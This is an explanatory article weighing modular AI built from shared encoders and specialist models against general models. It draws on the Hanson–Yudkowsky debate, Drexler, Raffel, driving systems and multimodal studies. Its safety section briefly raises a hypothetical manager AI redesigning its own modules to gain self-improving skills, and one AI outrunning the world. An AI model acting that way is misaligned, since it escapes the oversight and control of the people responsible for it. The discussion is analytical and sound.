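# Modular AI built from shared encoders and specialised task models: the case for and against

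## What the modular proposal says, and the terms it uses

Modular AI is a loose term for AI systems built from parts that people can train, reuse or replace separately. Some researchers and commentators also expect AI to become an ecosystem of small models, each made for one job, with many sharing the same components. People usually compare this to Lego. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, uses "Lego-like" to describe systems that grow by adding small specialised models instead of enlarging a single one. Others expect people to use a few general models for most work, each covering a very wide range of tasks and usually steered by plain instructions. One contributor to the online discussion *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* said that AI could have become a world of composable services but instead became "three big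 labs with three big foundation models".

### One camera, three jobs

The owner of a camera above a loading bay might want a count of the people in view, the text of any signs, and a warning of damage to the goods. One solution is to install three complete neural networks that each start from the raw video. The modular solution is to pass each frame once through an encoder, which is a network (or the first part of one) that turns raw input into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. Three small networks, called task heads, each use those numbers to produce one of the outputs. An encoder that feeds several task heads is called a shared encoder.

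Sharing an encoder is attractive because the encoder is usually the largest part of the model and takes the most computing. *Reusing Deep Learning Models* (Davis, Jajal and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical vision model as a "backbone" (the encoder), a connecting section and a head. Most of the training goes into the backbone, and the head is often the smallest piece, so running the backbone once instead of three times saves a lot of computing. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues designed Meta's image encoder with this saving in mind and, in *DINOv3* (2025), describe it as most useful on small devices. Their largest version has 7 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is a lot for a device such as a camera. So they also made smaller versions by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

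*DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026) describes a real system with this layout. The DINOv3 encoder feeds a small shared layer, which feeds one head that detects objects and another that marks out regions of the image.

Engineers usually train these parts in stages. Siméoni and colleagues pretrained their encoder on a huge collection of images without human labels, using a training signal that comes from the images themselves. A base model is a pretrained model that people use to make specialists, and a specialist is a model trained or adapted for one task or a narrow family of tasks. Making a specialist takes little compute if engineers freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a head. Fine-tuning continues to train the pretrained model itself, for example on photographs of broken crates. In end-to-end training, engineers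 train all the parts together on the final task, so a missed crack can change weights in any layer.

Let E be the encoder and h₁, h₂ and h₃ the heads that count people, read and look for damage. For a frame x, the three outputs are h₁(E(x)), h₂(E(x)) and h₃(E(x)). While E is frozen, the owner can retrain h₃ without changing the other two outputs. If the owner instead fine-tunes E into a new encoder E′ that is better at damage, the people counter receives E′(x), which it was not trained on. The owner must then either retrain the other heads or run two encoders and lose the saving from sharing one. Cavagnero, Norouzi and colleagues (2026) make this point in *PMT* about a recent family of fast image-segmentation models, which divide a picture into labelled regions. Each task and dataset needs its own fine-tuned encoder in these models.

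Freezing the encoder also has a drawback, because each head must then work with the encoder as it is. The models in that family insert task-specific inputs into the encoder's own layers, which only works if the encoder can adapt to them. When Cavagnero and colleagues froze the encoder and removed the separate task modules one at a time, the score on a standard segmentation measure fell from 56.4 to 52.0, then to 6.8 when they removed the last module. To address this, they added a small network outside the encoder, which leaves the encoder unchanged.

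### Sharing a design and sharing trained weights

People use "reuse" to mean different things, only some of which involve a shared part. Davis and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In conceptual reuse, an engineer rebuilds a method or architecture from a published description. In adaptation reuse, the engineer modifies a model that somebody else trained for use on a new task. In deployment reuse, the engineer converts a finished model to run in a different software or hardware environment. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) applies the same three categories to work in the natural sciences.

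The Lego forecast depends on the distinction between sharing an architecture and sharing weights. Two companies can use the same network design, software libraries and chips, train on different data, and end up with models that have no learned weights in common. If one company's model gets better at reading faded signs, the other company gains nothing. If both had downloaded the same trained encoder, both could adopt the improved version, even if one of them would never have paid for the improvement by itself. This is a large part of the forecast's appeal. Evidence that everybody uses the same kind of network, or the same tools for running networks, doesn't establish the forecast.

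### Four arrangements under one name

Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, report that modularity has no universally agreed definition, and they list reusing, combining and replacing modules as separate properties. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, counts a model as modular if it can be rewritten as f(x) = φ(m₁(x), …, m_M(x)), where each m is a module and φ combines their outputs. Salatiello counts even the stacked layers of an ordinary deep network as modular structure. This definition suits a survey, but it doesn't specify who made the modules or whether one can be removed. Four arrangements recur in arguments about the forecast, and some are better evidence for it than others.

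The loading-bay camera is an example of a shared encoder with many heads. The Lego comparison fits this arrangement best, provided that different people make the encoder and the heads and that a buyer can mix them. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes an ambitious version with separate encoders for speech, images and text. Their outputs go into one common representation space, and a router, the component that directs each request to a model, activates the modules each input needs. Plugging in a new module would add an ability without retraining the rest.

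Another arrangement is one base model with many adapters. An adapter is a small set of added weights that specialises a base model, so a company can store one large model and a small file for each speciality. Developers can also combine adapters. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Guaraní, a South American language with no annotated data for training a grammar parser. Researchers can train one module for the language and another for parsing, then use them together to parse Guaraní, although neither was trained on that task in that language. But an adapter works only with its own base model.

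A mixture of experts is a single model containing many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each fragment of text. One organisation normally trains the experts together, and nobody sells or swaps them separately. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found that experts in a standard model of this kind tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation rather than in subjects, and that keeping only the quarter most relevant to a subject reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Microsoft's *Toward modular models* describes exceptions, in which separate contributors train the experts and someone adds the routing afterwards. But the popularity of the ordinary kind is weak evidence that a trade in separate modules would work.

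The last arrangement consists of several complete models, or agents, that pass text to each other. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a hypothetical manager AI that delegates work to experts. To make a video essay, one model would write the script, another would read it aloud and a third would draw the pictures. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, tried a large version of this arrangement, collecting 61 language models from academic contributors and combining up to 32 of them.

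Such systems resemble Lego in that swapping one text-writing model for another is fairly easy. But each reused part is a whole model that processes input in its own way, without a shared encoder. To combine models at the level of their weights, Feng and colleagues first had to distil each contribution into a copy of one common 7-billion-weight model. Five "specialist" agents may also be one general model with five sets of instructions, and such a system supports the case against modular AI. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* describes, and objects to, the common practice of sending all of an agent system's requests to a single general model.

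### The argument in five premises

The full forecast is that independent makers will supply encoders, heads and task models that others will assemble into most of the world's useful AI. It rests on five premises.

1. Useful work divides into recurring parts. Finding people in an image has to be a step that warehouses, hospitals and carmakers all need in roughly the same form. This is a premise about jobs, before it is one about networks.

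2. One encoder serves many tasks well. Its numbers must preserve the fine strokes that a sign reader needs as well as the rough shapes that a people counter needs, and they must also serve tasks its makers never had in mind.

3. Parts made by different people can be joined and replaced cheaply. This depends on the interface: what one part passes to another, including its format and its meaning. Two encoders can both output lists of 1,024 numbers and mean entirely different things by the 17th. Where parts don't match, engineers can train a stitching layer, a small layer that converts one network's representations into a form another can use. The cost of that has to stay low.

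4. Specialists compete with general models. They needn't win everywhere. They do have to be good enough, or cheap or fast enough, to repay the trouble of choosing and assembling them.

5. A market supplies and maintains the parts. Somebody has to earn enough from an encoder to keep fixing it. The forum post on specialised AIs expects companies to lease each other's specialists, because leasing saves them from gathering the data and training a model themselves.

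The forecast would change if any one of these conditions were missing. If work doesn't recur, companies have no standard product to sell. If no encoder is widely useful, each task model needs its own, and developers share only ideas and code. If joining parts is expensive, a good encoder supports only its maker's own product line. If general models do the same jobs as well for the same money, buyers have no reason to assemble separate parts, even if those parts fit together well. And if nobody maintains the parts, a careful company will build its own.

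A forecaster who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance that all of them hold at about 33%. The premises are probably not independent, because an excellent shared encoder would both help specialists compete and attract sellers. The true figure is therefore likely higher than 33%, but it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely premise.

Weaker forecasts depend on fewer conditions. The forecast that thousands of specialists will run on one company's base model requires recurring work, a base model that adapts well to many tasks, and specialists worth having. It does not require parts from rival makers to fit together, and the one company can handle supply and maintenance. A manufacturer that reuses its own encoder across its own products has even fewer conditions to meet, because it controls both sides of every connection.

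Eric Drexler, a longstanding advocate of the specialist view, makes a different prediction in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), that large general models will remain and specialise in coordinating smaller ones. This version doesn't need a common encoder as long as the models communicate in text. But Drexler also expects them to move from text to passing representations directly, and the proposal would then again depend fully on the premise that models can be joined easily.

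### The claim that such a world would be safer

Advocates often add that AI made of narrow parts would be less dangerous. This is separate from the claim that the market will adopt modular systems, because they could be widely adopted without making anybody safer, or be safer and still be less widely used than general models.

Drexler argues that separate components with defined interfaces let people isolate, monitor and constrain a risky capability, and that models from different makers can check one another. The forum post relies more on narrowness, since a chess program that turned malevolent could still output only chess moves. Microsoft's researchers also cite accountability, because if one expert turns out to have learned from private or copyrighted data, users can remove it without retraining everything else.

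The same writers see ways the proposal could go wrong. Drexler warns of new risks from novel combinations of harmless parts, and from a coordinating model that has few abilities of its own but directs enormous resources. The forum post, which describes its thoughts on safety as "highly speculative", raises the concern that a manager AI could start to redesign its modules or build new ones, and so gain the skills to improve itself. How well the chess argument applies also depends on which of the four arrangements people have in mind. It applies well to a people counter that outputs a single number, but poorly to a language model that writes free text for other programs to act on, even if its makers call it a specialist.

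## Forecasts of a trade in AI parts, from 2008 to now

In late 2008, before today's encoders existed, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute then hoped to build an AI that could improve itself, debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. They argued about a trade in AI parts, including whether AIs could pass each other "cognitive content", meaning what a system has already learned (such as a trained encoder) rather than the raw data it learned from (such as photographs).

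### The 2008 argument

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), Yudkowsky described the world he thought Hanson expected, but warned that he might have misunderstood Hanson's view. In this world, many AIs trade knowledge and skills widely. Each has human-level skill and common sense in one field, and none can do everything. Yudkowsky thought this wouldn't happen, for two separate reasons.

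The first was that narrow AIs with humanlike skill would be hard to make at all. Human abilities come from many specialised parts of the brain working together, so an AI with humanlike skill at only one job would be like an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. Chess was an exception, because IBM's computer Deep Blue won in an inhuman way. But he expected an AI able to do biology research to need machinery that would also let it learn many other jobs.

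His second reason was that learned content is hard to transfer between systems. A programmer in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but could not buy ready-made learned content to plug into a new system, and every project had its own architecture. He argued that even two AIs running identical code would have trouble. If each sees an apple for the first time, forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, their thoughts are in effect in different languages. They could match up one concept by looking at the same apple together, and build a common language from many such matches. (A stitching layer works roughly this way, learning from pairs of representations of the same input.) But this takes work, and much more of it when the architectures differ. Yudkowsky expected programmers to take some standard examples and redo the learning instead, especially as computing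 got cheaper.

He allowed that AIs from one family of code might share content if their designers planned for it, and that superintelligent AIs would probably manage to translate each other's content. He suspected that before AIs reached that point, greater sophistication would make sharing harder.

Hanson replied three days later, in *Shared AI Wins*, that the variety of architectures was a sign of a young field. He argued that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail. As people learn what works, network and scale effects lock in a few popular designs, and competitors then vary the details. Visionaries like to use their own designs, but commercial developers try much harder to match standards. He also thought AI would need an enormous amount of content, so people who started from scratch would usually lose to groups that pooled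 their content.

Hanson and Yudkowsky cared about this because it affects who benefits from an improvement. Suppose ten projects each find one improvement a month that makes a system 5% better. If every project can use all ten improvements, all the systems get about 63% better each month and stay level. If nothing can be shared, each system gets only 5% better, and a project that learns to find two improvements a month will be nearly six times as capable as its rivals after three years. Yudkowsky expected a much more extreme version of the second case, in which one AI improved itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected the whole AI sector to grow quickly together. Yudkowsky added that even a lively trade among AIs would not save humans, who cannot install the upgrades in their brains.

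In a closing post, Hanson traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how much architecture matters. He used "content" for a system's small modular features and "architecture" for its most important and least modular ones. If systems improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share it, then one project can't easily get far ahead of the rest. To do that, a project would need a long series of private architectural insights, each giving it enough extra power to find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰). Hanson thought even this fell far short of what Yudkowsky predicted, and he saw no evidence that such a series existed.

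### The 2023 scoring

In 2023 *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviewed the two men's debate by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened next. It called Hanson the clear winner on the exchange of cognitive content.

One piece of evidence was that developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on a single architecture, the transformer. They also routinely reused the representations from BERT, a language encoder released by Google, and from networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, for tasks those models' makers hadn't planned for. They could adapt a language model to handle images without great difficulty. They could also average the weights of two differently fine-tuned diffusion models, which generate pictures, and get a working model that meaningfully combined the two. The reviewer granted that the AIs weren't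 trading anything themselves, since humans were doing it for them.

Several commenters judged the point the other way. One argued that a developer can train one language model on another's outputs, but can't improve its representations by giving it access to the other's. The same commenter thought that weight averaging worked only for diffusion models. Another pointed to results with image classifiers and language models, but added that the models must share a starting point and the early part of their training. Most large language models don't share these with each other. A third objection was that developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away, which would be surprising if Hanson were right.

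The BERT and ImageNet examples refute part of what Yudkowsky wrote. He had asked whether there was any standard learned content that a programmer could buy and plug into a new system, and by 2023 there was plenty, much of it free. But they don't test his argument about the apple. A new task head for BERT is trained on BERT's own representations, so it learns to use them from the start, and there is no second system with its own concept of an apple. The averaged diffusion models don't test the argument either, because two fine-tuned versions of one base model are closely related, and Yudkowsky had already made an exception for AIs from one family of code.

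The commenters' evidence is also weaker than it looks. Developers may have left language models unjoined because they had little reason to join them. One commenter pointed out that most language models are trained on very similar text, so joining two of them adds little, while joining a language model to a vision model adds an obvious ability. Two others disagreed about whether someone could make a translator by connecting an English-only model to a Japanese-only one, using under 1% of the computing that went into training the two. The more optimistic commenter didn't know of anyone who had tried. Experiments on joining separately trained networks are better evidence on this than anything in the debate.

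Hanson was right that people would reuse learned parts. That supports the premise that one encoder can serve many tasks, but it gives much weaker support to the premise that parts from different makers will fit together.

Hanson was also wrong about what the shared content would be. In 2008 he had high hopes for Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, and he expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. They didn't, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores that prediction in Yudkowsky's favour. Hanson had also dismissed the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture as "pure fantasy", yet that roughly describes how developers pretrain large language models. In his defence, he also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows, and a model trained on a large share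 of the world's text does inherit them. But the Lego forecast depends on developers buying finished parts from other AI developers, and they don't have to do that to give a model this knowledge.

Hanson later described a field that built on its earlier work less than he had predicted. In *AI Architecture*, a post written after the arrival of large language models, he observes that AI developers "repeatedly start over with new architectures" when they could have kept building on old ones. He was looking back over several decades, so the remark doesn't rule out a recent convergence on transformers. But it suggests that such convergence can be temporary, and that parts made for one design may lose their value when developers move to the next.

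### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made a book-length case for something close to the world Yudkowsky had ruled out. He called it Comprehensive AI Services. In his account, general intelligence is the ability to develop and supply whatever services people want, including services that develop new ones. A large collection of systems can have that ability even if no single system does.

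Much of his case rests on how engineers already worked. They built broad systems by combining narrower ones, so a self-driving car that talks to its passengers would contain components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting meaning. He thought it was a mistake to start by imagining one system that does everything and then ask how to divide it. He also doubted that end-to-end training could produce such a system, and called generality "a challenge, not a default". He asked what inputs, internal design and measure of success would make one network learn conversation, driving and AI research, each efficiently and well. Researchers in 2019 were having trouble transferring skills even between similar video games.

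He also argued that components learn better when they aren't confined to one application. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them in playgrounds, so a model of human behaviour trained only on driving data may miss something a driver needs to know. A component trained on human behaviour in many settings could be used in cars and other products. This is a good argument for broad training, but it doesn't clearly favour separate components, because a single general model can be trained on the same range of settings.

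Drexler pictured general ability as a space of tasks covered by narrow services, like tiles, with broader services as bigger tiles. A system would turn a request into a list of numbers, much as an encoder does with an image, and look for the services whose lists were closest to it. He noted that an existing algorithm could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds. If a request fell into a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive service would develop a new tile to fill it. General ability would depend on the area the tiles covered together, so developers would have less reason to make any one tile as large as possible.

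OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. The language models that followed could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions without a separate network for each. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems providing these services. He granted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, undercut his argument that combining such varied abilities in one system would be too complicated. But he still thought his general picture fitted the facts quite well, because companies were selling services and adapting general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and instructions. He now argued that general ability makes specialising easier. His more recent forecast, in which large general models coordinate smaller ones, follows from his concession.

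### The dispute over GPT-4

In an online discussion of whether ChatGPT-4 was more unified than Drexler's writing had implied, one participant argued that the world had only a handful of AIs in any sense that mattered. Many copies of GPT-4 were running, the participant said, but nobody had ever doubted that AIs could copy themselves, and these copies had the same memories and largely the same values. GPT-4 also wasn't modular. Drexler had described services that people would combine like products in an economy, which is different from a few labs each having one big model.

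The other participant conceded that GPT-4's generality and lack of modularity counted against Drexler, but defended a narrower claim. GPT-4 answered requests, which fitted Drexler's prediction of bounded services, rather than making plans and coordinating with its own copies to pursue long-term goals. The participant added that modularity might appear later at another level, just as the economy divides up labour even though a human assistant can be a generalist.

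To some extent they were arguing about different things. Whether many copies of a model would act as one agent matters a great deal for safety, but it has little to do with whether developers will assemble AI from separately made parts. On that second question, the two largely agreed that GPT-4 was evidence against Drexler's forecast. They also nearly agreed on a test. The critic accepted that millions of fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would look somewhat like what Drexler predicted. He saw no sign of this for the largest models in 2023, but he did see something like it among smaller open ones such as Llama and Falcon.

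### Raffel's ecosystem

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher who has built large language models, wanted to extend what was happening among those smaller models. In a 2023 talk, he proposed replacing the single general model with an ecosystem of thousands, or even hundreds of thousands, of specialists. A user would still type any request and get an answer, but a router would pick suitable specialists, and the system would combine them when a request needed several skills. He said that this "doesn't really exist yet".

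He had evidence for the separate pieces. His group had fine-tuned a model with 11 billion weights on the few examples that users would otherwise include in each request to GPT-3, which has up to 175 billion weights. The smaller model was more accurate on a set of standard language tasks and needed about a thousandth of the computing for each answer. After about 16 answers, this saving made up for the computing used in fine-tuning. Even then, he called the comparison horribly out of date. For routing, he pointed to methods that describe a task by how it changes a model's weights, so that similar tasks get similar descriptions. The supply of specialised models had also started to grow, and he counted about 4,500 adapters on one public site.

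The boldest piece was merging, which means combining the weights of several specialists into one model. Let θ₀ be the weights of a base model, and θ₁ and θ₂ the weights after fine-tuning it on two different tasks. In its simplest form, merging adds both sets of changes to the base:

θ = θ₀ + (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀)

The merged model can often do both tasks without further training. With a more careful method, Raffel's group merged two or three specialists with almost no loss in performance. Training one model on all the tasks together still usually worked a little better. Nobody had yet built a system that chose the right specialists for a request and merged them on the spot.

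The formula's subtractions and additions only make sense if each weight in one model corresponds to the same weight in the others, so merging requires specialists with the same architecture and, in practice, usually the same base model. An audience member asked what would happen if people built thousands of specialists around GPT-2 and then somebody trained GPT-3. Raffel answered that the ecosystem could contain both kinds, but that most of his merging methods wouldn't work between them. Sharing therefore works well within a family of models, but a new family has to start its own collection, which is close to the exception Yudkowsky had made 15 years earlier.

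Raffel also had a political motive. He worried about a few rich, profit-seeking institutions controlling very powerful technology, and he hoped that many people could improve an ecosystem together. When another questioner pointed out that one company could build the whole ecosystem for itself, he agreed.

### What each forecast implied for 2026

None of these forecasters named 2026, so we have to infer what someone who held each view would have expected by now.

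Yudkowsky's views in 2008 implied that AIs with humanlike skill in one field would be capable in many others, and the general models of 2026 fit this well. His views also implied that developers would do all their training in-house and that improvements would stay with the developers who found them. Instead, developers download each other's encoders, and several labs have general models of similar strength.

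Someone who believed Hanson would have correctly expected a dominant design, but would also have expected each serious project to build on a growing stock of shared content. That stock exists, mostly as open models and adapters, but it is much less clear that the best general models depend on it. Raffel complained in 2023 that a lab wanting a better model would throw out the old one and train a bigger one from scratch.

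Raffel's proposal was more a research programme than a prediction, but an optimist in his audience might have hoped that by 2026 a public system would route requests among thousands of specialist models and rival the best general ones. The 2026 experiment that pooled 61 academic language models is a real but small step in that direction. Even there, the researchers had to bring the models into one family before they could merge any weights.

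Drexler's forecast is the hardest to check, because a service can be narrow or broad and almost anything a company sells through an interface counts as one. Read in 2019, however, it implied a testable claim, that translation, coding help and medical answers would mostly come from different networks. In 2026 they often come from the same network with different instructions.

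## Splitting a task into parts or training it as a whole

A trade in AI parts depends on customers in different industries wanting the same parts. In *What are the biggest current impacts of AI*, a LessWrong discussion, an engineer working in the field argued that they do. The engineer wrote that companies using deep learning were each building their own solution by hand, although their problems had very similar forms. Each company starts with measurements, wants a classification or an outcome, and divides the problem into submodules that are often the same as everyone else's. For example, anybody with a video feed wants to know what is in the picture and where.

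The engineer expected platform wars to leave one to three winners, who would train the common components and handle payment and cross-licensing. The engineer gave the example of a piece of chewing gum on a factory floor. Nobody would pay to teach one robot to recognise it, but a robot with a licensed perception component would classify the gum as trash, because other robots use the same component.

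The person who started the discussion wasn't convinced, because only a smallish share of companies need to identify people in video. Also, every algorithm turns inputs into outputs, so two algorithms can have the same abstract form without either being able to do the other's job. They also pointed out that the existence of companies shows that economic work divides into pieces a human can do, but not that it divides into pieces a much narrower system can do.

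In reply, the engineer said that AI systems all need the same chips, drivers and other software, and that networks for similar problems can often share an architecture. Robots with different jobs would also need similar networks to recognise objects, predict how things and people will move, and find a path. Even if the weights were totally different, companies could share the code and repeat the training on their own data.

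Much of this reply is about sharing designs and code, which wouldn't enable the factory robot to recognise gum. The list of physical tasks is better evidence, since recognising a pedestrian is much the same task for a delivery robot as for a car, and developers already use the same image encoders for many such tasks. But the engineer gave no similar list for office work, and didn't answer the point about pieces that need human-level ability.

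### What splitting gains

When a task is split, each part can learn from more data. An Effective Altruism Forum post proposed making a video essay with separate script, voice and image models, and compared this with training a single network on whole YouTube videos. The author expected the single network to produce nonsense, because one measure of error would have to cover the words, sound and images together, and because there are far fewer finished videos than texts, recordings and pictures.

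This is a good argument when matched data is scarce. But the parts in the example aren't very narrow, and the script would come from ChatGPT, a general model. Information is also lost between the parts, so a voice model that receives only the script can't pause for a picture.

Splitting also makes a system easier to test and repair. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, compare AI systems with cars, which mechanics can fix by replacing the faulty part. Repairs used to be harder because a door from one Ford Model K, for example, didn't fit another without adjustment. They argue that interchangeable parts depend on specifications of what a part should do and how to check that it has done it. Parts built on language models often lack both. For example, a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris could mean a drive from Venice, California to Paris, Texas.

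A people-counting model is easy to specify because a person can count the people in the frame and check the model's answer, but a scriptwriting model is much harder to specify because nobody has a list of correct scripts. Splitting a task therefore helps most in the kind of perception work the engineer had in mind.

### What gets lost between the parts

Suppose a perception module turns a scene x into a description p(x), and a planner then chooses the action g(p(x)). If two scenes have the same description, even the best planner must choose the same action in both. A description that records only each pedestrian's position and speed will be identical for a man waiting at the kerb and a man at the same spot who is leaning into the road. An engineer can add a field for posture, but must first realise that it matters. Uncertainty is also lost when the module passes on only its most likely answer.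 If it gives an object a 60% chance of being a plastic bag and a 40% chance of being a rock, but passes on only "bag", the planner cannot allow for the rock.

Mistakes also accumulate. If each of five stages is right 95% of the time when its input is right, and no later stage corrects an earlier mistake, the whole system is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). To reach 95% overall, each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time.

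Real mistakes usually aren't independent, because fog or darkness can make several stages fail on the same frame. This overlap raises the system's overall accuracy. If all five stages failed on exactly the same frames, the system would be right 95% of the time. If no two ever failed on the same frame, it would be right 75% of the time, so assuming independence already gives a figure close to the worst case.

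Later stages can also correct earlier stages' mistakes. When a detector misses a cyclist in one frame, a tracker can fill the gap using the frames just before and after. If the system corrected half of each stage's mistakes, the total would rise to about 88%. However, the 95% may be too high. A planner tested on carefully hand-labelled scenes may do worse with the slightly misplaced boxes that a real detector produces.

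A single network has the same problems, since it also has to detect the cyclist before it can brake for her. The difference is that end-to-end training adjusts the later layers to work with the imperfect output of the earlier ones, and adjusts the earlier ones to reduce the mistakes that affect the result.

### Driving

Self-driving cars are the best-documented test of the two approaches, because several companies have tried both. Tesla began with a design close to the modular ideal. According to the transcript *Tesla AI day 2021*, its engineers started with a network that detected cars, soon wanted to detect traffic lights and lanes as well, and settled on a shared backbone with a head for each task, the same layout as the loading-bay camera. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, called such networks "hydranets", after the many-headed monster. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Andrej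 Karpathy Discusses Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, PyTorch*, Tesla had 48 networks making 1,000 distinct predictions, and a full build took 70,000 hours of processor time.

Tesla has since replaced this with one large network that takes in video and produces the steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads its AI team, explained why in a talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). He said the modular system had been much easier to debug, but the interface between perception and planning was "very lossy", and passing uncertainty through the whole system was very hard. His team also couldn't write down what good driving is. In one of his examples, a car crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. It's obvious from the video that the road is clear and the car should cross, but it is hard to write a rule that weighs the unpleasantness of a puddle against the risk of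 driving on the wrong side of the road.

The puddle example is an argument against handwritten rules and only indirectly against modules, because a separate planner can also be a trained network. The point about the interface applies more widely, and would also hold for a perception component from an outside supplier, who would know even less about what the planner needs.

Training the whole system at once also has drawbacks. Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of input comes to about two billion tokens (small pieces of data), which the network must reduce to roughly two, for steering and acceleration. With so much input and so little output, a network can easily learn accidental correlations. Tesla addresses this with the huge amount of driving data from its customers' cars, which most companies don't have. Its network can also still predict objects, traffic lights and road edges. The car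 doesn't need these predictions to drive, but engineers use them to see what went wrong.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved in the same direction, but not as far. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry once used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green. It calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models.

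*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's current design. One encoder combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for fast reactions. A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Waymo trains these parts together, end to end, and they pass each other learned representations, which can include details that engineers didn't specify. The parts also produce explicit lists of objects and road features so that people and programs can check the system's work. A separate validation layer then tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

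A system can have modules and still train as a whole. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov made this point in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He favoured "a few large components" and said there was no consensus yet on whether to use just one. The article suggests that both camps exaggerate their differences, noting that Wayve, a startup known for end-to-end driving, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram.

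Waymo insists on keeping some separation between the parts of its system. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they didn't meet its safety bar. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting otherwise. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its long head start. Waymo's safety record is strong, with more than 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, but it can't show which architecture is better, because Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps that Tesla does without.

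The companies' points of agreement matter more for the Lego forecast. Every car needs perception, as the engineer said, yet these companies have given up their collections of narrow modules. The modules that Waymo kept are large, and their interfaces come from training them together, so a rival couldn't use Waymo's encoder in another car without retraining whatever reads its output. The part that draws most on AI from outside the company is based on Gemini, a general model. This gives some support to the questioner on LessWrong, since the rare cases in driving seem to need broad knowledge of the world.

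### Joining vision to language

Researchers can make cleaner comparisons with models that handle both images and text. In a late-fusion model, an image encoder processes the image and passes its output to a language model. In an early-fusion model, small patches of the raw image go almost directly into the same network as the text.

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models from scratch, most with between 300 million and 4 billion active weights. With the same amount of computing, early-fusion and late-fusion models made about equally good predictions, though early fusion did slightly better among the smaller models. Early-fusion models also trained faster, used less memory and needed fewer weights. After further training on questions about images, a 1.5-billion-weight early-fusion model averaged 47.6% on a set of tests, against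 46.8% for late fusion.

This counts against the idea that a separate encoder is naturally the better design. It is weaker evidence against reuse, because Shukor and colleagues trained all the encoders from scratch too. They did run one test that started from a finished part, a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. A model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data, but on text and illustrated documents it could need up to a trillion. Shukor and colleagues thought that training from scratch might still be more efficient once the language model's own training was counted. Somebody who can download that model free doesn't have to repeat that training, so reusing it can save them a lot of computation.

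*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues at Tencent and elsewhere, 2026) compares models with and without a ready-made image encoder at 11 sizes. The models without one were worse on images throughout the range, and at the largest amount of computing tested they needed about 1.6 times as much to match the others. But they improved faster with more computing. If the trend continues, they will catch up at around 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of what developers use for a recent flagship model. The paper predicts that they will catch up first on science and mathematics questions. Captions and reading text in images will take much more computing, presumably because they depend more on fine detail.

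Two months later, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University reached a different conclusion in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. They pointed out that an encoder combines earlier training on images, weights used only for images, and a position in front of the language model. They trained every part themselves on the same data and varied these features separately, counting all the computing that went into each finished model.

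Pretraining the encoder separately gave no advantage. An encoder trained from scratch with the rest of the model did as well as a pretrained one, even when the researchers did not count the compute used for pretraining. When they added vision to a finished language model, again without counting that compute, the pretrained encoder did worse than the new one. Reserving some weights for images did improve results. In one comparison, a model with an encoder scored 44.4% on questions about images, and a model without one scored 39.0%. When the second model was given the same number of extra weights but text could use them too, it scored below 39%. The image-only weights did not have to be in a separate encoder. A model with them in the first eight layers of the language model scored 45.0%, but one with them in the last eight scored only 35.1%.

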